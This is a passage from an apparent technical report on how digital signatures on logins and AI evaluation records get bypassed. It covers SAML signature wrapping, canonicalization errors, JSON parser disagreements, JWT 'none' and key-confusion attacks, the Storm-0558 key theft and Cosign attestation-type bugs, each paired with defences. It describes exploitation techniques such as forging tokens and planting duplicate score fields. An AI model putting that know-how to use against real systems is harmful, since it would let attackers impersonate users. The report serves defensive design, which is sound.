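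PortSwigger also found a new kind of failure, in the canonicalization step. Ruby-saml and several PHP libraries use libxml2, a widely used XML library, to put a document into canonical form. Libxml2 fails on some unusual documents and returns an error with no output. The SAML libraries ignored the error and hashed the empty output as if it were the assertion.

The digest of an empty string is a fixed value that anyone can look up. Once the library is comparing that value with itself, the check passes whatever the assertion contains. The attacker still needs a valid signature, but in ruby-saml, PortSwigger combined the failure with a parser differential, so a genuine signature over something else was enough. PortSwigger calls a message that passes this way a "Golden SAML Response".

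| Software | Affected by the canonicalization failure | Patched release |
|---|---|---|
| ruby-saml | Up to 1.12.4 | 1.18.0 |
| xmlseclibs, a PHP library for XML signatures | 3.1.3 | 3.1.4 |
| php-saml, from OneLogin | Versions before the patched releases | 2.21.1, 3.8.1 and 4.3.1 |
| SimpleSAMLphp | Through xmlseclibs | Latest version, or the existing one with xmlseclibs 3.1.4 |
| XMLSec Library and Shibboleth's xmlsectool | No | None needed |

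Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025) and the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-66578 Detail* describe the same mistake in ruby-saml and xmlseclibs. Packagist's *PKSA-67d7-mg8j-87zx Security Advisory* lists the php-saml releases. Users who installed ruby-saml 1.18.0 in March were already protected from both December flaws, but users of 1.12.4 were still vulnerable even though it was a patched version.

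SimpleSAMLphp is the most worrying entry in the table because it had resisted every test in 2012. The project's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) confirms that an attacker could fabricate a message that websites would accept, and traces the cause to libxml2.

### Handing over only what was verified

GitHub and Somorovsky et al. propose much the same design rule. The verifier should pass the application only the content it has verified, so that the application has no other assertion to use.

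Somorovsky and colleagues describe the benefit formally as a game. The attacker receives a document containing a genuine assertion, combines it in any way with a forged assertion E, and sends the result to the website. The attacker wins if the website bases its login decision on E. In every product tested, the chance of winning was either negligible or 1. If the signature module passes on only the parts whose hashes it checked, the chance is negligible, because E would need its own valid signature.

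A proposed variant supports applications that need the whole message. The signature module attaches a random l-bit value to the signed parts and passes the value to the claims module, which accepts only parts that carry it. The attacker then has to forge a signature or guess the value, so the chance of success is at most max(ε, 2⁻ˡ), where ε is the chance of forging a signature.

The rule would have stopped the wrapping attacks of 2012, including those on messages signed as a whole. It would also have stopped attacks that deleted the signature, because the verifier would have had no verified content to pass on. It works against the round-trip attack if the application receives the verified content itself and not a copy that a program has saved and parsed again.

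To prevent the two-parser flaw, the verifier should take the digest from the record whose signature it checked, and then pass on only the content that matches that digest. Somorovsky and colleagues' rule, "Only process what is hashed", would not have been enough, because ruby-saml did hash the forged assertion and the digest did match.

The empty-string failure shows that the form in which a verifier passes on data also matters. In 2012, SimpleSAMLphp was meant to check a digest computed from its copy of the assertion and then read the login details from that copy. When canonicalization fails, the digest covers an empty string, but the copy still contains a full assertion. A stricter verifier would give the application the exact bytes it had hashed. Here there would be none, so the application would have no username to accept.

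The rule does not prevent some other failures. An early version of SimpleSAMLphp accepted an outer signature made with any key, and a verifier with that fault would pass on forged content as verified. *CVE-2026-15981* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a WordPress login plugin whose signature function could return three results: valid, invalid or error. The plugin counted an error as valid, so a stranger could log in as an administrator by sending a malformed message. The verifier also has to treat every result except "valid" as a failure.

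### The same mistake in 2026

Few developers had adopted the rule by 2012, and Somorovsky and colleagues give practical reasons. Signature libraries often return only true or false, so developers do not know which elements the library checked. Some companies verify signatures on a separate gateway, made by another firm, before the message reaches the application. Removing the unsigned parts can break later processing, and SAML's rules do not allow the extra attribute that would mark the signed parts.

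These problems have persisted since the study. NVD's *CVE-2026-18092 Detail*, published on 3 August 2026, reports that Net::SAML2, a Perl library, checked the signed part of a message but then searched the whole document for the username. Version 0.86 fixes the flaw. Four days earlier, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58066* (2026) reported that the chat program Rocket.Chat verified signatures without tying them to the assertion it used. Following the rule would have prevented both flaws.

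The login software authentik had two such flaws within months of each other. OSV's *CVE-2026-25922* (2026) records one in February that affected certain settings. authentik's *CVE-2026-47201* describes another, fixed in version 2026.5.1, in which the software verified the attacker's own assertion but read the identity from a forged one.

AI has made such flaws easier to find. Antipov (2026), in *Всего месяц работы* ("Just a month's work"), reports that Eric Chiang, chief technology officer of Oblique, spent a month using Anthropic's Claude Opus to audit almost every SAML implementation he could find. Claude found complete login bypasses in four projects. In one of them, the PHP library LightSaml, different components treated different elements as the one the signature protected. Claude also found ways around the signature checks on less-studied messages, such as logout requests, in twelve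 projects.

Another of the four also involved authentik, but the flaw was different. An attacker who could choose their username at the identity provider could put an XML comment in it, causing authentik to link the attacker to someone else's account. The misleading text was inside the signed assertion, so giving the application only signed content does not help unless the application also reads that content as the signer wrote it.

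Chiang concluded that mature SAML libraries had become much harder to bypass, while new ones kept repeating old mistakes, and advised developers not to write their own. But mature software can still have serious flaws. CESNET's *Shibboleth Service Provider fixes a critical vulnerability*, a notice from the Czech academic network dated 30 November 2026, describes a flaw that let strangers forge logins from any trusted identity provider in the default configuration of every version since 2.0.0. The notice does not say whether wrapping was the cause.

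Trail of Bits argues that organisations should replace SAML with OpenID Connect, a newer login standard that uses JSON and keeps signatures separate from the content. The login company SSOReady similarly argues that any signing system should convert the message to bytes, sign those bytes, and send them with the signature. This removes the movable pointer, but two programs can still interpret the same JSON differently.

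### Which AI formats have movable signatures

OMS avoids the pointer problem by design. Its signature covers the entire in-toto statement, according to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, so there is no signed fragment to move elsewhere in the envelope. DSSE also avoids canonicalization to reduce the attack surface, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *DSSE* page. An evaluator who publishes a test result as an in-toto attestation in a DSSE envelope gets the same protection.

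The DSSE protocol also explicitly requires software to give the application the same bytes it verified and forbids extracting the content from the envelope again. A developer could still break this rule, for instance by writing a verification function that returns only true or false and leaving other code to reopen the file. SAML developers, however, could make the same mistake while following their standard.

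OMS still has one pointer, from the signed statement to the model's files. The rule applies there too, so a program should load the files it hashed, not another copy. The Coalition for Secure AI advises verifying a model again just before loading it, which serves this purpose.

Bills of materials need more care because a valid signature may cover only one component. CycloneDX, which has XML and JSON versions, permits signatures embedded in the inventory, including signatures on individual components. Software that reads the inventory has to identify which entries the signature covers and use only those. Putting the whole inventory inside a signed in-toto statement, as ralphbean proposes, avoids the problem because one signature then covers every entry.

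Although C2PA does not use XML signatures, its manifests are also checked in two stages. The verifier has to check the signature on a list of hashes, then check each statement against its hash in that list. The application should display only the statements that pass. Manifests are also often embedded in the file they describe, as PDF signatures are. Attackers have changed what people see in signed PDFs without invalidating the signature.

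## Ambiguous encodings and how to sign exact bytes

Two parsers can interpret the same record differently even when a signature covers all of it. The 2025 attack on ruby-saml worked because two XML parsers interpreted one document differently. Parsers also differ in how they interpret JSON and YAML, the formats of most AI claims. OMS statements and in-toto test results use JSON, and Hugging Face's evaluation files use YAML.

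### One record, two scores

Suppose Alder Lab's signed record contained the score field twice, first as 83.4 and then as 38.4. The official JSON specification warns that software behaves unpredictably when names repeat, but it does not specify which value to use. A leaderboard could display 83.4 while a buyer's software rejected the model for scoring 38.4, and both would have checked the same valid signature. Very large numbers and differences in letter case cause similar problems.

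| In the signed record | One program's reading | Another program's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "score" twice, with 83.4 and then 38.4 | 83.4, if the parser keeps the first value | 38.4, if the parser keeps the last value |
| "score" with 83.4, then "Score" with 38.4 | 83.4, if the parser treats the names as different | 38.4, if the parser ignores letter case and keeps the last value |
| A test run numbered 9007199254740993 | The exact number | 9007199254740992, if the parser stores numbers in double precision |

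Double precision, a common 64-bit number format, can hold every whole number up to 2^53 exactly, but only some of the larger ones. Two neighbouring run numbers above that limit may therefore look like the same run.

If the signature covers the exact bytes, an outsider cannot add a second score after the lab has signed. But a dishonest lab could include two scores from the start and point to the lower one when an auditor asks. An honest lab is also at risk if its software pastes someone else's text, such as the developer's description of the model, into the record without checking it for extra fields.

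### What the parser surveys found

The security company Bishop Fox tested 49 JSON parsers for its 2021 report *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*. When a field appeared twice, seven kept the first value, while most parsers keep the last. Given a number made of 96 nines, different parsers returned the exact number, a rounded version, 0, or 9223372036854775807, the largest whole number many programs can store. Every language in the survey had at least one parser with risky behaviour. The parsers that came with a language tended to follow the specification most closely, but many developers had switched to faster ones.

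To show the consequences, Bishop Fox built a demonstration shop with two services. One checked each order and passed the original text to the other, which charged the customer. An order repeated the quantity field for one product, and the first service read the quantity as 1 while the second read it as -1. The customer got $700 worth of goods for $300. The order had passed a schema check, which tests whether fields have permitted types and values. Such a check runs on the parser's output, and the parser had already discarded the negative quantity.

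The shop example was invented, but attackers have used repeated fields against real software. The Go Blog cites CVE-2017-12635, a flaw in the database CouchDB. CouchDB used one parser to check which roles a new user had asked for and another to grant them, so users could make themselves administrators.

Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) examined how Go reads JSON, XML and YAML. When a field appeared twice, Go's standard JSON parser kept the second value. It also ignored letter case when matching field names. Its documentation said the parser preferred exact matches, but a later "Score" still overrode an earlier "score". Developers could not turn off case-insensitive matching, and Trail of Bits found no such behaviour in the default parsers for JavaScript, Python, Rust, Ruby or Java. The company considers it the most critical pitfall in Go's JSON parser and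 had found serious vulnerabilities caused by it in clients' software.

Trail of Bits also wrote a single file that Go's JSON, YAML and XML parsers each read differently. Every JSON file is also valid YAML, so a YAML parser can read a JSON record without raising an error. The YAML parser was case-sensitive, so it picked a different field from the JSON parser. It also rejected exact repeats of a field name, which Trail of Bits thinks all parsers should do. The XML parser skipped everything that did not look like XML and found a third value inside a text string. In a similar case, HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, read a JSON reply with an XML parser, which let attackers bypass a login check.

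These disagreements are still common. Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026), in *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, tested 41 parsers from ten languages and two database engines and found exploitable differences in 59.7% of the possible pairs. They started from documents likely to cause disagreement, so the figure does not mean that most pairs disagree about ordinary records, but an attacker can choose such documents too. They also audited about 20 open-source projects and found three ways around checks on incoming data. One was in HAProxy, which sits in front of websites and passes on requests. Its JSON functions often returned different values from those that the server behind it would read.

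According to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*, version 1.27 introduced a stricter JSON package that returns an error for repeated names and distinguishes letter case by default. The old package still accepts repeated names, and Go will support it indefinitely, so developers have to opt in to the new one. Even if Alder Lab's own software uses the new package, a reader's software may not.

### Canonical JSON

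With canonicalization, the signer and the verifier both remove harmless differences in a JSON record, such as extra spaces or the order of fields, before hashing it. A widely used method for JSON is RFC 8785, a 2020 specification by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. It is an informational document, not an official internet standard. The software does the following:

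1. It removes spaces and line breaks between the parts of the record.
2. It writes text and numbers as JavaScript would, so 83.40 becomes 83.4.
3. It sorts the fields by name, including fields inside other fields, but leaves lists in their original order.
4. It encodes the result as bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text.

For example, `{"score": 83.40, "benchmark": "HarborQA"}` becomes `{"benchmark":"HarborQA","score":83.4}`.

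Rundgren and colleagues require that names within an object not repeat, that text be valid Unicode, and that numbers fit double precision. Larger or more precise numbers must be written as text, in quotation marks. These rules would exclude a record that repeats the name "score" and require Alder Lab to write its long run number as text. They would still allow "score" and "Score" in the same record, because the names differ.

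Canonicalization can also erase differences in how numbers are written, even when those differences matter. If Alder Lab wrote benchmark versions as numbers, 2.1 and 2.10 would have the same canonical form, and a signature for one would be valid for the other. Writing the versions as quoted text would keep them distinct.

The rules against bad input work only if the software enforces them. Canonicalization software often receives its input from an ordinary JSON parser, which may have discarded a repeated field. An outsider could then add a forged score in front of the genuine one. The verifier's parser would keep only the last value, which is genuine, so the canonical form would still match the signature. A different program that read the original file and kept the first value would get the forged score. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require applications to check the input against the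 rules before acting on it.

A mismatch can also make a genuine signature fail. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a parser that automatically converts dates to its own format and writes "07:45:10Z" back out as "07:45:10.000Z". The time is the same, but the text and therefore the digest are different. Keeping such fields as plain text until after the signature check prevents this. Rejecting a genuine signature is safer than accepting a forgery, but a user who sees many false alarms may stop checking signatures.

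in-toto used to rely on canonical JSON. The security company X41 D-Sec reviewed its specification and its Python and Go software in February 2023. One of the resulting entries in in-toto's issue list has the title "JSON parsing differences can make the same signature verify for different payloads". In in-toto's *Security Audit '23*, the project describes the informational findings, which included this one, as not relevant to the framework's security. But it was already moving away from canonicalization. Google Summer of Code's *in-toto*, a page about a student project to add DSSE, states that in-toto should avoid canonicalization "for security reasons".

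### Text that canonicalization drops

XML documents can contain comments, which are notes for human readers that programs usually ignore. Most SAML software uses canonicalization methods that remove comments before hashing, so adding a comment to a signed document does not invalidate the signature.

In 2018, Kelby Ludwig of Duo Security reported that attackers could log in as someone else by inserting a comment into a signed SAML username. Okta's *A Breakdown of the New SAML Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* explains that the comment splits the username into two pieces of text. The signature check removed the comment before checking the full username, so the signature remained valid. But some SAML libraries read only one of the pieces. If a library read only the last piece, a user with the account "not-an-admin" could insert a comment before "admin" and log in as "admin".

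The attacker needed no key and added no forged assertion. Okta recommends removing comments before reading the document, or rejecting any username field that contains more than one piece. Another form of canonicalization keeps comments, but Okta points out that it would be hard to get every vendor to use it.

A related flaw affected Node-SAML, a JavaScript library, until version 5.1.0. Trojanowska-Korepta (2026), in *CVE-2025-54419*, traces it to processing instructions, a rarely used XML feature for passing notes to particular programs. The signature library broke the canonicalization rules by treating the text of an instruction as part of the username. A second parser, which read the username for the login, dropped the whole instruction. An attacker could delete any characters from their own signed username by turning them into an instruction, for example changing "fakeadmin" to "admin".

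Neither mistake was exploitable alone. The fix left the faulty canonicalization in place but made Node-SAML read the username only from the verified content. The same rule stops signature wrapping. With the fix, the application would receive "fakeadmin", the text the library had checked.

The JSON standard doesn't allow comments, but many parsers accept them. Bishop Fox found cases where one parser skipped a field as part of a comment and another read it as data. A strict parser would reject the whole record.

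### Signing the bytes and their type

DSSE avoids these problems by signing the record exactly as the signer wrote it. The verifier never has to rewrite the record, and it checks the signature before anything parses the contents. DSSE's designers wanted to reduce the attack surface and also to sign any kind of data, while in-toto's old signature format worked only with JSON.

The signature covers a second item, the declared type of the contents, which tells software how to interpret them. Without it, someone could present a signed record as a different kind of document. The software joins the type and the contents, called the body, into one string before signing. This step is called *pre-authentication encoding* (PAE):

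PAE(type, body) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(body) + SP + body

SP is a single space, + joins the parts, and LEN is the length in bytes, written as an ordinary decimal number. The signature is σ = Sign(sk, PAE(type, body)).

Take a very short body, `{"score":83.4}`, which is 14 bytes long. The type that in-toto uses for its statements, `application/vnd.in-toto+json`, is 28 bytes long. A real in-toto statement would have a longer body, but the method is the same. The software signs this string of 56 bytes:

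`DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 14 {"score":83.4}`

The lengths fix where each part ends. Without them, type "test" with body "result 83" would give the same string as type "test result" with body "83". The lengths make the two strings different (`DSSEv1 4 test 9 result 83` and `DSSEv1 11 test result 2 83`), so a signature on one is not valid for the other.

The DSSE envelope is usually a JSON file itself, but it stores the body in base64, which represents bytes as letters, digits and a few symbols. Reformatting the envelope therefore doesn't change the signed bytes.

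Software still has to build the string correctly. In June 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *@sigstore/core has DSSE payloadType type-binding failure* (2026) disclosed a flaw in one of Sigstore's JavaScript libraries. The library kept only one byte of each character in the declared type, so some unusual characters produced the same bytes as ordinary letters. Someone could therefore change the type after signing without invalidating the signature.

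The database rated the flaw moderate, and version 3.2.1 fixed it. An attacker could not alter the signed body or substitute another type written in ordinary letters. A verifier that accepted only types on a fixed list would have rejected the altered type, but one that tolerated unknown types could have misinterpreted the record.

OMS combines DSSE with limited canonicalization. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the signer puts the list of a model's files into canonical form before signing it. The verifier checks the signature on the list it received and then extracts the file digests, so it does not need to recreate the signed text from a parsed copy.

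### Credentials with an outside vocabulary

Some signed credentials use *linked data*, in which an external vocabulary file, called a *context*, defines the field names. The context might define "score" as a test's measured accuracy and give that meaning a unique identifier. Software can then combine records from organisations that use different field names for the same thing.

One common method replaces each field name with its identifier, turns the record into separate statements, and puts those into canonical form. The signature covers the statements but not the original field names, which causes a problem if an application checks the signature and then reads those names.

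Suppose Alder Lab's credential gave a score of 83.4 and a baseline of 71.0, the result of an older model. A dishonest distributor could swap the two field names in the record and point to a different vocabulary file that swaps their definitions too. The statements would stay the same, so the signature would still be valid, but a program that read the "score" field would get 71.0.

Reviewers raised this concern with the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the Data Integrity standard for such credentials. The standard describes a context check for applications to run before they use the data. The application compares the record's vocabulary files with those it was written to use. If they differ, it either rejects the record or translates the statements back into its own vocabulary. After translation, "score" would again be 83.4.

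The application also needs to guard against changes to the vocabulary file at a familiar web address. It can keep its own copy or compare the file with a known digest. Data Integrity also has a variant based on RFC 8785, in which the signature covers the field names and the addresses of the vocabulary files. Swapping the names would then invalidate the signature, but changing the contents of the files would not.

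If the context check is left to the application, one that reads only ordinary JSON might skip it because the signature has already passed. A linked-data library could do the check automatically.

### Choosing between the two

Rundgren and colleagues' main argument for canonicalization is that a signed JSON record can remain JSON, which people can read in a log and ordinary software can process. A database can split the record into fields, store them, and later write them out in a different order without invalidating the signature. With DSSE, the database also has to keep the original bytes, and people have to decode the body before they can read it.

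Linked-data canonicalization can also support *selective disclosure*, in which someone reveals part of a signed record and proves that part is genuine. Once a record consists of separate statements, the signer can sign them so that the holder can withhold some. A developer could then show a buyer the safety score from a confidential audit without revealing the rest.

Exact-byte signing can also achieve this if the signer first hashes each field with its own random value, which stops people from guessing the hidden contents, and signs the list of hashes. The developer can then reveal one field and its random value, and the buyer can hash them together and check the result against the signed list.

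For a record like Alder Lab's, exact-byte signing seems the better choice. The lab writes the record once, and nobody has a good reason to rewrite it. A reader who loads the data into a database can store the original envelope beside it. Canonicalization makes more sense when records pass through systems that cannot preserve the original bytes, provided every system enforces the same restrictions on input.

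Exact-byte signing does not stop two parsers from interpreting the verified bytes differently. If Alder Lab signs a record with two scores, DSSE will protect both, and two parsers may still read different ones. Switching to a binary format would not necessarily help, because Bishop Fox found many of the same problems in a brief test of CBOR (the format COSE signatures use) and three similar formats.

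The remaining defences depend on how parsers behave and how the record is designed. Bishop Fox advises developers to make parsers return an error for repeated field names and for numbers they cannot represent accurately. Trail of Bits recommends using the same parser in every service that handles a document and rejecting unknown fields. An evaluator can run its record through a strict parser before signing and write version numbers and long numeric run IDs as text. The reader's software should apply the same strict rules, since a dishonest evaluator would skip these precautions.

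## Confusion over algorithms, keys and claim types

To check a signature, a verifier needs to know which algorithm the signer used, which key to apply and what kind of claim to expect. Many signed documents contain this information, which helps software that handles documents from many signers. But the verifier reads this information before checking the signature, so an attacker who can edit the document may be able to change how the check works.

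Most published cases involve *JSON Web Tokens* (JWTs), short signed records that websites use for logins. OpenID Connect, the standard Trail of Bits recommends instead of SAML, relies on them.

### The flaws of 2015

A JWT has a header, a payload and a signature. The header contains the name of the signing algorithm, and the payload contains the claims, for example that the user has logged in as an administrator. The issuer encodes both as plain characters, joins them with a full stop and signs the result:

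m = base64url(header) + "." + base64url(payload)

A JWT's signature covers exact bytes, so JWTs avoid both canonicalization and the movable pointers of XML. But Tim McLean reviewed JWT libraries in several programming languages and reported in a guest post for the login company Auth0 (2015) that many of them had the same two flaws.

One flaw involved an algorithm called "none", which marks a token as unsigned. The standard included it for tokens whose integrity another mechanism had already verified, and it was one of two algorithms that every library had to support. Some libraries treated a "none" token as validly signed, so an attacker could set the algorithm in the header to "none", remove the signature and write any claims they liked.

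The other flaw, *key confusion*, arose because JWTs support two kinds of algorithm. With RSA, the issuer signs with a private key and anyone can verify with the public key. With HMAC, the issuer and the verifier share a secret key k. The issuer computes a tag t = HMAC(k, m) for the message m, and the verifier recomputes the tag and compares the two. Anyone who can check an HMAC tag can also make one, so k has to stay secret.

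Most of the libraries had a function of the form verify(token, key). The application supplied a key, and the library took the algorithm from the header. Suppose a website expected RSA and supplied its public key, pk:

- If the header specified RSA, the library ran Verify(pk, m, σ), which succeeds only for signatures made with the private key.
- If the header specified HMAC, the library checked whether σ = HMAC(pk, m). Anyone could compute that value, because pk is public.

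The signature covers the header, but this did not stop the attacker, who wrote a new token with a tag that matched the new header instead of altering an old token under its old signature.

By the time McLean wrote, most libraries rejected "none" whenever the application had supplied a key. McLean thought this sensible but insufficient, since attackers could still choose among the other algorithms. The better fix was for the application to specify both the algorithm and the key, as in verify(token, algorithm, key). An application that needed several algorithms could keep a separate key for each and use a key ID in the token to look up the right key and algorithm. An attacker who changed the ID could only select another pair that the application had already approved. McLean also proposed dropping the algorithm field from the standard.

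### RFC 8725 and its successor

The IETF kept the field but restricted how software may use it. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (RFC 8725; Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, February 2020) requires libraries to let the application list the algorithms it accepts, and to use only those. Each key must be used with exactly one algorithm, and the library must enforce this when it checks a signature. The one-algorithm rule is enough to stop key confusion, because a library that has stored pk as an RSA key will not use it for HMAC.

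Sheffer, Hardt and Jones are working on a replacement, which was still a draft in their version of 21 August 2026. The July version, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (2026), covers attacks found since 2020. For example, some applications had "none" on a case-sensitive list of forbidden algorithms but ignored case when they later read the field, so an attacker could get past the list by changing the capitals. The draft recommends a list of permitted values instead, because nobody can list every unsafe spelling in advance.

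Written rules have not stopped software from accepting the "none" algorithm by mistake. *JOSE* (Madden, 2026), a draft to deprecate the algorithm, cites a website that lists 17 public reports of this error. Two of the flaws the draft names have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The original standard already prohibited accepting unsigned tokens by default, so these developers had either missed the rule or broken it by accident.

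An update to Authlib, a Python library for building login servers, introduced the same flaw. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-28802* (2026), tests showed that version 1.6.5 began accepting a "none" token with an empty signature, which it should have rejected. Applications became vulnerable by upgrading, without any change to their own code. Version 1.6.7 fixed the flaw.

Madden's draft would require application developers to turn "none" off by default and enable it only for operations that need it. Existing systems could continue to use "none". A format for AI attestations has no existing users to support, so its designers can leave out an unsigned mode.

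Attackers try to exploit token flaws. The Hacker News' *Active Exploitation Attempts Target WSO2 API Manager JWT Bypass* (2026) reported attempts in September to use forged administrator tokens against WSO2 API Manager, which companies use to control access to their online services. In November, OffSeq's *Red Hat Security Advisory* (2026) listed a critical validation flaw in PyJWT, another Python library for these tokens.

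### Keys supplied by the document

A JWT header can also contain a public key. A signature that matches that key proves only that whoever wrote the token holds the corresponding private key, and an attacker can generate a key pair in seconds.

Authlib had this flaw too. Debian's *CVE-2026-27962* explains that Authlib used the key in the token's header when an application called its verification function without one. Returning an error would have been safer. An attacker could sign a token with their own private key, put the matching public key in the header and log in as anyone. Version 1.6.9 fixed the flaw.

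SAML messages can contain certificates, which creates the same risk. Mladenov, Mainka and Feldmann (2014), in *Verification of SAML Tokens*, call the attack *certificate faking*. The attacker signs a message with a new key, and the website verifies the signature with the attacker's key without checking whether it belongs to a trusted identity provider.

Some tokens contain a web address from which the verifier fetches the key. An attacker can insert an address they control, or one inside the verifier's network to make the verifier request private data for them. Sheffer and colleagues recommend fetching keys only from a list of permitted addresses. They also require the application to confirm that the key belongs to the issuer named in the token.

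A signed document can safely include a certificate if the verifier checks the certificate before trusting it. An OMS signature file includes the certificate or key so the user doesn't have to find it, but the user's own settings determine whether to trust it.

Those settings need protection too. Mladenov and colleagues tested 22 services that accepted SAML logins. In six of them, an attacker could add a certificate to the trusted list by luring an administrator to a malicious web page, which silently submitted the change through the administrator's browser. Some of the six had resisted every other attack in the study.

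### Unsigned documents accepted by default

A verifier can also accept an unsigned document that has no "none" label, as the Java version of OpenAthens did in the 2012 tests. Mladenov and colleagues give an example of a faulty function that checks the signatures in a message and returns "false" if any is invalid and "true" otherwise. A message without signatures contains no invalid ones, so it passes. Only one of the 22 services had this kind of flaw. The researchers had expected few, since most developers knew of the attack.

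This kind of flaw still occurs. Intruder's *CVE-2026-96760* (September 2026) describes a third flaw in Authlib, affecting versions up to 1.7.2. JWTs use a compact layout, but the underlying signature format also has a JSON layout. The function that read the JSON layout returned the contents as verified even if there was no signature and the application had supplied no key.

Encryption can hide a missing signature. In March 2026, Ireland's cybersecurity centre (NCSC Ireland, 2026) warned of a login bypass, with a severity score of 9.3, in the Java library pac4j-jwt. An attacker could write an unsigned token with any username and role, encrypt it with the server's public key and send it to the server. Successful decryption did not show who wrote the token, because anyone can encrypt a message with a public key. Sheffer and colleagues require libraries to let applications distinguish signed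 tokens from encrypted ones, and to reject the whole token if any layer fails its check.

A verification policy should therefore explicitly require a signature. This matters for Hugging Face's evaluation files, where the verifyToken is optional. A program that relies on verified scores has to treat a score without a token as unverified, even if no check has failed.

### Tokens meant for someone else

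A company's identity provider typically issues tokens for many services, and each token has an *audience* field naming the service it is for. A service that does not check this field will accept genuine tokens issued for any of the others.

Mladenov and colleagues found this flaw in 17 of the 22 services, even though researchers had known of it since 2008. They describe two ways to exploit it. A developer could present their token for the development team's site to the sales team's site, where they had no access. An attacker could also set up a harmless service, such as a weather forecast, collect tokens from people who log in through the shared identity provider, and use those tokens on other services.

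The audience check was much more widely neglected than the signature check, perhaps because omitting it causes no trouble in normal use. Sheffer and colleagues require an issuer that serves more than one recipient to include an audience, and a recipient to reject a token that has no audience or the wrong one.

Alder Lab's record doesn't need to specify an audience, because a published benchmark score is for everyone. A signed approval, however, needs to include the approved use, and each system has to check that this matches its own use. If the quality team in ralphbean's example approved a model for an internal search tool, a system that serves customers should not accept that approval.

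### Storm-0558 and the scope of a key

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals by signing their own login tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the Board links it to the Chinese government.

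Microsoft had one login system for consumers and another for businesses and governments, each with its own signing keys. The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to the consumer system, so it should have worked only for consumer email. But customers had asked for a single web address that listed the active keys of both systems. Microsoft provided one but did not adequately update the code that its own applications and its partners used to check tokens, so that code did not distinguish between the two sets of keys.

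Microsoft's enterprise email service should have accepted a token only if it had a valid signature from an enterprise key. In effect, it also accepted tokens signed with consumer keys. The key was on Microsoft's list, Microsoft owned it and the signature was valid, but the service did not enforce the key's *scope*, meaning which claims the key may sign and which systems should accept them.

The key was also too old. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process was linked to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still active.

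The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023, and the next day it received alerts from a monitoring rule it had written. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not find until 26 June that the tokens had been signed with its own consumer key. It then investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

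The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. According to the Board, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued to replace its keys. The Board also said that if the enterprise service had rejected consumer keys, the hackers could not have reached the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer, although consumer accounts would still have been exposed.

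Several of the Board's recommendations would limit the damage from a stolen key:

- Cloud companies should use separate keys for separate customers, so that one theft exposes only one of them.
- They should replace keys automatically and often, for example every month.
- All their services should use the same code to check tokens. Microsoft had used several libraries, which made correct checks harder to enforce and the repair slower.
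- Where possible, they should record every token they issue and reject any that is not in the record. Google does this for as many of its tokens as it can.

Alder Lab might sign its AI attestations with one key for trial runs on a test server, which many employees can access, and another for published results. A reader who accepts any key belonging to Alder Lab would accept a forged "published" score signed with the trial key. The lab has to announce what each key is for, and the reader's software has to reject signatures made with a key meant for another purpose. With Sigstore, each key lasts only minutes, so this restriction has to apply to the account named in the certificate.

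A policy that accepts NVIDIA's signature on its copy of Llama 3.1 should not accept NVIDIA's signature on a statement about how Meta trained the model.

### One type of attestation accepted as another

Cosign is Sigstore's tool for signing and checking software containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. A container can have several attestations, and a user can ask Cosign to check for one of a particular type. In August 2022, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-vjxv-45g9-9296* (2022) disclosed that this check could succeed when the container had no attestation of that type, as long as it had a validly signed attestation of any other type. The flaw, CVE-2022-35929, had a severity score of 7.1, and version 1.10.1 fixed it.

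GitLab's *CVE-2022-35929* (2022) identifies a public container that reproduces the fault. The container had a signed vulnerability scan but no inventory in the SPDX format, yet Cosign's check for an SPDX inventory passed. The scan's attestation was genuine, but Cosign accepted it in place of the type the user had requested.

This kind of mistake could be serious for AI models, because OMS and in-toto encourage people to store different claims about a model side by side. Suppose a company requires a signed safety evaluation before it deploys a model. Almost every model will have a signed build record, because build systems can sign them automatically, but a safety evaluation takes time and may not have been done yet. With a fault like Cosign's, the build record would satisfy the requirement, so if a team forgot to run the evaluation, an untested model would go into use without any attacker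 being involved.

DSSE's signed type field would not prevent this, because it identifies both records only as in-toto statements. The records differ in the predicate type inside the statement, so the verifier has to compare the predicate type with the one the policy requires.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026) reports a similar fault in another Cosign command, which could print "Verified OK" for an attestation of the wrong type or one whose contents it could not read. The cause was faulty error handling for older signature files and a skipped type check for the newer bundles. Users could avoid the problem by turning on an option to check the claims, and versions 3.0.6 and 2.6.3 fixed it. The database rated the flaw moderate, but the result is the same as in 2022 for a reader who relies on the type to tell a safety evaluation from a build record.

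Limiting each key to certain claim types provides a second defence. If the policy accepts safety evaluations only from the evaluator's key, a build record signed with the build system's key can't pass as a safety evaluation, even if the type check is broken. This defence doesn't work if one automated system signs everything with the same key.

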